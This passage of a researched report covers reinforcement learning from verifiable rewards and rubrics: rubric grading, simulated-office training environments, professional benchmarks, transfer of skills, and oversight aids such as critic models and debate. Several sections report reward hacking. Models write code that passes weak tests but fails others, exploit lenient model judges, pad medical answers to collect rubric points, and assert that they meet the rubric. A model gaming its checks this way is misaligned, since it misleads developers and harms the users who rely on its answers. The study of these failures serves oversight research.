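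*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes what the falling pass@256 means. The paper tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that its base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Pass@256 fell overall because the model stopped solving others. With training limited to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining on problems the model can already solve.

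But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. A language model gives every possible solution at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking no solution is new. The two sides partly disagree about how rare a solution must be before finding it reliably counts as a new ability.

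Improvements on individual steps can also combine into what looks like a new skill. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument, with theory and experiments in which training on solvable sub-tasks produces complex solutions that the base model lacked. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) is more cautious, saying that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

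*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and concluded that training built these features from scratch. This shows that training did more than change which existing habits the model used, but it does not show that the new features let the model solve problems it previously could not.

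Two surveys suggest that each side may be right in some cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved, but says that training mostly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an experiment, ProRL, that kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks but levelled off on others. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

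The distinction matters less to someone who asks a chatbot a question once, since a model that is right 90% of the time is far more useful to them than one right 10% of the time. It matters more for a hard research problem whose answer can be checked reliably, where a user can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to work.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Lambert's description of verifiable rewards as exact, unlike a reward model's scores, is fair for a sum with a known answer but less so for a program, because a set of tests covers only some of the ways a program can fail. Training reinforces whatever passes, so a model can learn to satisfy a faulty check without doing the task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, it produced programs that failed many of the other tests.

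Multiple-choice questions have a milder version of this problem. DeepSeek used 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Training reinforces the reasoning before a lucky guess as strongly as the reasoning before a sound answer.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that models can improve at combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among many, by learning superficial shortcuts. It also concludes that measured gains depend more on exploitable weaknesses in the evaluator when the reward is less independent of the model being trained. A rising score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the intended skill, so developers need to test the model with checks they didn't use in training.

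DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases for more than 7,600 programming contest problems whose official tests were not public. It then removed any test that rejected correct solutions submitted to the contest websites, and selected tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions.

### What people still supply

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But people still had to write the original problems and work out what counted as a correct answer. R1's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, and about 8,000 software bugs from real projects, each with tests for the repaired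 code.

Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because they are difficult to check automatically. Software engineering tasks could be checked, but the checks took so long to run that the company used little reinforcement learning on them. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. This was a much smaller gain than in contest mathematics.

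Tasks such as writing have no known answer to check a response against and no test to run. Guo and colleagues had human annotators create demonstrations for tasks without a reliable reward, and limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred steps.

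## 2025–2026: Rubrics and simulated workplaces

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning for tasks that have no known answer or test suite, such as giving medical advice. A doctor can write a rubric for a particular question, and a model can grade thousands of practice answers against it. Developers also use rubrics in simulated offices, where a model works with files and software and a grader examines the results.

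### From a checklist to a reward

The expert gives each criterion a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets. The most common formula is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

where a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their baby has a fever. A rubric might give 5 points for saying that a baby under three months old needs urgent medical care, 3 points for asking the baby's age, and −4 for recommending aspirin, which can seriously harm children. An answer that gives the warning but also recommends aspirin, without asking the baby's age, earns 5 − 4 = 1 of 8 possible points, so its reward is 0.125. Leaving out the aspirin would raise the reward to 0.625. The policy writes several answers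 to the same message, and GRPO compares their rewards as it does with automatic checks.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives points for avoiding a fault instead of subtracting points for committing it. The same answer then earns 5 of 12 points, or 0.42. The higher score makes little difference to training, because for this rubric the second score is two thirds of the first plus one third, and GRPO removes such differences when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. The two formulas lead to different training only where the first has turned a negative total into zero.

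Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that an automatic check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. Adding criteria allows partial credit, so the policy can learn from a group of answers even if none of them is fully correct.

One of their rubrics grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be only partial. It gives fewer points for details such as showing the calculation. Checking only the final number would leave the explanation ungraded. One weakness of the rubric is that an answer recommending the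 full 780 could still earn about 40% of the points.

People who write rubrics told The Verge that they often spend 10 hours or more on one, and *Feeding the machine* reports that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands for each training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person. Developers therefore have a strong reason to let models write some of them.

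### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known public set of expert rubrics, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. In one conversation, the user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. A response earns points for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. It is also graded on 16 other criteria.

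OpenAI built HealthBench to measure how well models handle medical conversations, not to train them, and a good score doesn't show that a developer trained the model on rubrics. But other researchers have used parts of it for training because it is one of the few large public collections of this kind.

A model does the grading, so the score is useful only if the model applies the criteria much as a physician would. Mahmoud and colleagues tested three leading models against human experts in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that weights met and unmet criteria equally, so a model can't do well by approving everything. This is within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and a similar test. But the result covers only how well models judge individual criteria, and a model that judges each one correctly can still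 prefer a bad answer if the criteria leave out what is wrong with it.

### Do experts need to write the rubrics?

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had models write most of their rubrics, usually from a reference answer. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged its answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on scores from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric.

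The best rubric method beat those scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing, because its multiple-choice questions have definite answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the answers during training and the finished models, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model scores highly.

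The researchers also compared human-written and machine-written rubrics by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on another 1,000:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
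| Rubrics that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The clinicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. Without the reference, the machine-written rubrics did 3.9 percentage points worse. An expert's time may therefore be better spent establishing what a good answer is than breaking it down into criteria. Expert answers were also much more useful for grading than for imitation, which produced the lowest score in the table. But the experiment used one small model and a weak judge, and the difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the machine-written rubrics were better.

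Experts may still be needed to predict mistakes. In a separate experiment, removing the negative criteria from the machine-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty writing useful negative criteria because doing so requires knowing which errors are common or dangerous.

Rubrics can also improve training on questions with known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which rubrics penalised bad reasoning that an answer check would have accepted. It also cites a study in which using automatic checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

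### Higher scores and worse answers

A policy can exploit mistakes by the judge or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, separated the two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the policy had just begun to earn credit for.

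With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields. The weak judge's rewards rose throughout training, but the medical policy trained with it peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge continued to improve.

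The judges' most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when an answer met only one part. They also credited claims that an answer implied but never made, and accepted answers that merely mentioned the right subject. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. This is much like the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, where larger models also delayed the decline.

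A better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. Even after training with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used a rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

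Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault. Software generated these training rubrics, but clinicians seem to favor inclusion too, though less strongly, since it accounts for about 76% of HealthBench's weight. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each training setup once.

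*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline in medical answers. It measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness, meaning whether an answer made the right decision for the user, with a separate set of physicians' criteria. Rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in text.

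Shortening the answers by 42% didn't make them more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. The researchers mainly blame adding up points. If a rubric gives 5 points for telling someone to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor reminders, an answer with all ten reminders and no ambulance scores twice as much as one that only says to call. The researchers confirmed this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

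They then divided each rubric into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all its criteria and avoided a specified serious failure. This raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, a clear improvement over ordinary rubric training, but the model's answers were still far less appropriate than before training. Having the judge read all the original criteria and give one overall score recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results this way.

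Fine-tuning on example answers from the rubric dataset did surprisingly well in this study. It left appropriateness above its starting level and improved the HealthBench score more than ordinary rubric training did. But it lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 41.1 to 36.0, while rubric training raised it to 44.7.

The results also varied by subject. In creative writing, two model judges that weren't given rubrics almost always chose the trained model. In science, one chose the untrained model 90% of the time and the other only 1%. Their disagreement is a good reason to be careful with rubric studies that rely on model judges, including the one that produced the medical results, which no clinicians checked.

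Rubric scores can mislead in other ways. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality systematically decline as the total rubric score rises. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models gained points by claiming that their answers were correct or met the rubric. Their scores fell when a judge required supporting text. In one run, all eight answers got full marks for 41.2% of the prompts, so training could no longer use the scores to favor one of those answers over another.

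Developers can watch for such problems with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes checking the policy every 20 training steps on unfamiliar prompts, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests the policy is learning the training judge's preferences. But this works only for faults that the rubric covers and the stronger judge can recognise.

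A broader objection to rubrics concerns how they combine different values. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning works with one reward and is poor at balancing several conflicting values. A weighted sum produces a single reward, but its weights determine, for example, how much a reassuring tone can make up for a less accurate diagnosis. An expert who considers both essential may not have such a trade-off in mind.

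### Inside an RL environment

Much professional work involves using software as well as writing answers, and a model needs an RL environment to practise it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gave an example in November 2026. A developer that wants its model to make better slides asks a data company for a clone of PowerPoint. The data company builds the clone and may hire consultants and designers to test it for faults and write the grading rubric.

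A complete environment has four main parts: software that gives the model tools, such as a spreadsheet or an email account; files to work on; a task, written as an instruction; and a grader that turns the result into a reward. The tests in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) use this design. Separate servers run the applications, and a judge reads the model's final response and any changes to its files.

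Suppose a model works for an imaginary mining company that is considering building data centres. Its task is to update a financial forecast with the latest electricity price. The old price is in a report, and the new one is in a later email. The developer starts several identical copies of the simulated office, and the model attempts the task in each. In some attempts it checks the email and updates the spreadsheet correctly, while in others it uses the old price. The grader checks the finished spreadsheets, and GRPO makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The developer then resets the office for the next task.

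Checking only the finished product can miss a bad process, so some developers add criteria for intermediate steps. But a detailed list of steps could penalise a model that finds a better method. If there are several good ways to make a forecast, for example, the grader has to recognise them all.

ChinaTalk reports that environments often have problems at first, such as bugs in the cloned software or a rubric that rewards the wrong behaviour. These mistakes waste computing power and money, since one study it cites found that practice attempts take more than 70% of the time in this kind of training. An environment also has to match the model's ability, so one that was useful a year ago may now be too easy.

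### Inventing a company

Real software projects supply much of the material for programming environments. Data companies buy private code repositories, which record old bugs and the changes that fixed them. A developer can restore the code to its state before a fix and ask a model to fix the bug. Office work rarely leaves such a record of a problem and its solution, so data companies pay professionals to invent both.

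凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, explains how Mercor does this. Mercor asks groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants to role-play a real team in their profession. They get email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and produce a hundred or more documents about one business project. The mining company's plan for data centres was one of these projects. A worker recalled spending 16 hours a day for several days on presentations, meeting notes and financial forecasts.

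A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the client's model fails. After finding such a task, the team writes its rubric and a golden answer. The first team's ordinary-looking documents make it possible to find these tasks, because a model that has to find one relevant email among a hundred files can fail in ways it wouldn't on a short question.

Other companies build similar worlds. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, describes a pillow company called Cirrus Sleep, invented by the data company Turing. Its imaginary employees have salaries, performance reviews and office gossip. They also often burn out and rarely take time off, so a realistic simulation may copy habits that nobody would choose to teach. Another simulation contains a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility,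 with more than 100 documents, including a death certificate.

Tight time limits can damage this kind of data too. A retail specialist Dzieza interviewed had to make models fail at tasks such as building an inventory dashboard. When Mercor cut the time allowed for each task from 8 hours to 3.5, she turned off Mercor's monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write prompts they couldn't answer. Tasks written this way may still be difficult, but they contain less of the professional knowledge the client is paying for.

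### Comparing models with professionals

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure whether models could do useful professional work. The test covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, modelling them on work they had done. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and may require reading several files and producing a spreadsheet, presentation or report. Tasks went through an average of five human reviews.

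For the main results, the researchers used 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 was more accurate, while Claude was better at things like document layout. OpenAI's own models had improved steadily.

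The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's raters had. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which made it a fairly good substitute for them in cheap testing. But the comparisons weren't fully blind, because the models had recognisable writing styles and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its name.

GDPval is much closer to real work than an exam, but it leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. The instructions contain everything the model needs to know, and the model gets one attempt without talking to anyone. Professionals often have to work out what a client wants, ask colleagues for missing information and change the plan when they get it. In another experiment, models did worse when they had less context. A good score therefore suggests that a model can do many well-specified assignments, but not that it can replace the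 professionals who normally do them.

The 2025 results are also no longer a guide to the best models, and newer versions of the test use different scoring. *WorkGenesis* (2026) used one such version, GDPval-AA v2 from the research firm Artificial Analysis, with two models as graders, and reported an Elo rating. An Elo rating shows how a model compares with other competitors, so it can't be compared directly with the 47.6% from 2025 to measure progress.

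### Tests in simulated offices

*APEX-Agents* (2026) moves closer to daily office work. Mercor built this test from 33 simulated worlds in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It has 480 tasks, which experienced professionals estimated would take them one to two hours each. Models have to find the relevant files and use several applications. When Mercor published the test in January 2026, the best scores on a single attempt were:

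| Field | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 27.3% |
| Corporate law | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% |
| Management consulting | GPT-5.2 | 22.7% |

APEX and GDPval use different standards, so these much lower scores aren't directly comparable with GDPval's. In GDPval, a model can win with imperfect work if the professional's is worse, but to pass an APEX task it has to meet every criterion. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time independently, it will pass only about 35% of the time. Such a strict standard makes sense for a contract where one wrong clause could be expensive, but under it a nearly finished draft that would save a lawyer an hour gets no credit.

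Mercor also has a commercial interest in the results, since a test that reveals a model's weaknesses can help sell the data to fix them. Scale AI has the same interest. Its head of research told The Verge that the company hopes customers will use its evaluations to find weaknesses and then buy the relevant data from it. Scale also helped produce the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of remote work by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), though researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety led the project. Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of APEX, which makes the scoring more independent, but Mercor's professionals wrote the tasks.

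### What caused the improvement?

Models have become better at professional tasks as developers have bought more expert data, but developers changed many other things at the same time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that, without further training, GPT-5 did better on GDPval when it spent more effort on reasoning. A prompt telling it to check its work and look at the finished pages raised its win rate by about five percentage points and removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A new model might therefore score higher mostly because it makes such checks automatically, rather than because it has learned more about a profession.

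Rubrics and environments are also hard to separate from other kinds of training. ChinaTalk reports that most of the gains in the French model Mistral Large 4 came from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from fine-tuning on examples. The newsletter suggests that Chinese developers may gain more from fine-tuning because they use more answers from stronger models. Those models may themselves have learned from expert-built environments, so expert work can help a model whose developer never bought it.

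Some gains may be specific to the test. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about the Chinese data trade, alleges that some companies publish a benchmark that most models fail and then sell training data closely matched to it. The article relies heavily on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. Even without any intent to game the benchmark, training in an environment that resembles the test could raise a model's score more than it improves the model's work elsewhere.

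A fair test of expert-written rubrics and environments would train copies of one strong model with the same amount of computing power and give only some of them this material. People with no connection to the data companies would then test the copies on real assignments. Gunjal and colleagues came closest, and their comparison suggests that expert knowledge improves a small model's medical answers, although a model can write the rubrics. Leading developers are better placed to run the experiment at full scale, but they keep most details of their training data secret.

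## Where human-authored data may run out

*Feeding the machine* says that a generally intelligent system trained on mathematics and accounting should, for example, also be able to prepare tax returns. If models generalized this way, developers could stop buying data one profession at a time. But Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor supplies experts, told the piece's reporters that reinforcement learning in practice has "a limited generalization radius", so developers have to build tests for everything they want a model to do well.

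Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reached a similar conclusion. He said that if the developers were right about general ability, they would need less human data as their models improved, but they are spending more on it. Kang expects good human data in each field to become the main bottleneck. Companies would then have to buy new data to automate each task, and again whenever the work changed.

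Foody earns more if developers believe this, though he also sees what data they order. Rising spending is ambiguous evidence, because developers could also pay more for data that improved a model at many tasks. The developers have the opposite interest. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's training methods aren't specific to mathematics, so progress in other sciences should follow.

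### Does mathematics training carry over?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | Imitation (SFT) | Reinforcement learning |
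|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval, following format instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA, questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

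Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, while imitation lowered several. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved more of the model's other abilities.

It is harder to say how much of the mathematical skill carried over. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the relative gain in mathematics, and report 79.6% for the reinforcement learning copy. Most of this comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. Without that test, the figure is about 15%. The base model answers only 10% of simple questions about a conversation, probably partly because it fails to give its answers in the expected form, so some of the gains may come from learning to do that.

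The effect also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not everything else.

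The researchers compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. A language model grouped the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy, based on binary search, in all 16 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts, though it might have appeared in a larger sample.

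Cheng and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of this process. Training favours the strategies that worked most often on similar training problems and eliminates the rest, but the favoured strategies keep their original proportions. If P₀ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy, then after training

P(valid strategy) = P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured)

Suppose the base model tries strategy A on a new question 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. On the training problems, A and B worked equally well and C didn't work. After training, the model uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. If only B works on the new question, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training helps with one question and hurts with another, although both are equally unfamiliar. This result assumes that training continues to its limit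 and that the model carries out every valid strategy correctly, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting particular scores.

### Transfer between simulated environments

Professional work usually takes many steps, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out that earlier transfer studies rarely covered such work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models in one environment and tested them in others. In the unfamiliar environments, the 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.32 points and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.44. Results varied a lot between environments, and some scores fell.

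*Gym-V* (2026) reports similar experiments with visual puzzles and games. Training on a broad range of puzzles improved performance on new kinds, while narrow training sometimes reduced it. For example, training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048. The researchers attribute this to default strategies that work in FrozenLake but fail in 2048, which fits Cheng and colleagues' account. Transfer was even weaker between games that took several turns.

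The best evidence for expert-built environments comes from *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes a simulated customer-support department. One pass of training raised a model's score by 11.39 percentage points on new tasks in the same environment, and by 4.5, 7.4 and 6.8 points on three outside tests. These gains are useful, but the paper presents the environment as one of several from Surge, which sells such products. Across these studies, training carries over to other tasks, but the benefit is usually smaller and scores sometimes fall, so Foody's phrase describes the results fairly well.

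The studies mostly used small models and few environments, whereas leading developers train in many more. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he thinks a model trained in many environments where it has to work out an unfamiliar situation will learn the general skill of doing so. It could then learn chip engineering on the job, without having trained on data from a chip factory. Greenblatt compares this with how models learn a large code base. He estimates that after an hour, a current model understands one about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

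Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, thought that expert data underlay most recent progress. Greenblatt replied that removing the last two doublings of such data wouldn't make much difference, because developers had mainly become better at designing environments and now used models to build them. He guessed that developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. His example shows that something can be indispensable despite a small share of spending, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's claim, which was about the value of buying more data.

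Patel also doubted that general intelligence can replace experience, since a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a quick learner with time to prepare would do fairly well. Neither had a measurement of how quickly models learn unfamiliar jobs, and Patel called the question empirical. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains that by November he expected superintelligence by 2030, though he had long argued that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive.

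### When the model overtakes its teachers

Even if every field needs its own data, experts may become unable to write it, because they can't demonstrate tasks they can't do themselves. In an interview published by Surge AI, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for the company, describes one that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all got wrong. The models wrote code to search for the answer instead of looking for the mathematical structure. GPT-5 solved the problem when he gave it the steps of the right method, so he could still demonstrate what the model lacked.

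According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Grechuk now designs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. The article doesn't say how many problems this applies to, but other mathematicians have had similar experiences. Bartosz Naskręcki spent about 20 years developing a problem that he contributed to FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problem's solution takes 13 pages. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts, according to NDTV's *Deeply Impressed*.

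FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, remained a useful test for only a few more months. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the section saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

Models were also solving problems whose answers nobody knew. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians chose 10 research-level questions unlikely to be in any training data for a February challenge called First Proof, and that models solved more than half, some with human help. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, in the newsletter thezvi, a single model produced them after attempting about 4,000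 problems, using an average of three hours of computing per solution found. In Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), Bubeck recalls that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data.

This makes an expert's worked solution less valuable, but the problem she wrote and its answer may still be useful. If a model solves a problem once in 11 attempts on average, it has about a 78% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then reinforce the model's own solution, provided that a person or an automated check can confirm that it is correct.

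People's judgments of model answers may therefore remain useful for longer than the answers they write themselves. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor now at OpenAI, had spent more than 40 hours failing to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimisation. With ChatGPT he solved it in 12 hours over three evenings, by his own account. The model proposed arguments, while Ryu caught errors and chose which directions to pursue. He and Bubeck also say that non-mathematicians who post long AI-written proofs online are usually wrong. Ryu couldn't have written the whole proof at the start, but his training let him recognise a bad step. The data trade had followed the same order. Interconnects reported that demand for basic written answers shrank first.

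Another advantage of mathematics is that a program can do much of the judging. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. In November 2026, thezvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. No person could reliably check the longer version by reading it. According to the newsletter, three of OpenAI's October manuscripts have since been withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs.

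Someone still has to translate the question into Lean correctly. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, claimed 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that some agents had produced valid proofs of misstated questions. Lean can check a proof against the formal question, but it takes a person who understands the original problem to notice that the formal question differs from it.

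### Help for people who judge

Most fields have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so a person or another model has to judge the work. Wen and colleagues showed that people can become worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after it has been trained with RLHF. Researchers have tried to help judges by having a model criticise an answer or argue against it. They have also studied what happens if the judges remain weaker than the model they are judging.

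In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and code written in reply, then lists the code's faults. To create training examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also used comparisons between criticisms to train a reward model to predict which were better, then trained CriticGPT against that model with PPO.

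On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those written by paid reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs, but it invented some problems, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This supports using people and critic models together, though the bugs that contractors inserted to create training data were ones that people already understood. A bug too subtle for any contractor to insert or recognise would be missing from that data.

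*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two copies of a model defend different answers and attack each other's claims, with a person judging who won. The judge doesn't need to find every mistake, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judges could see quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

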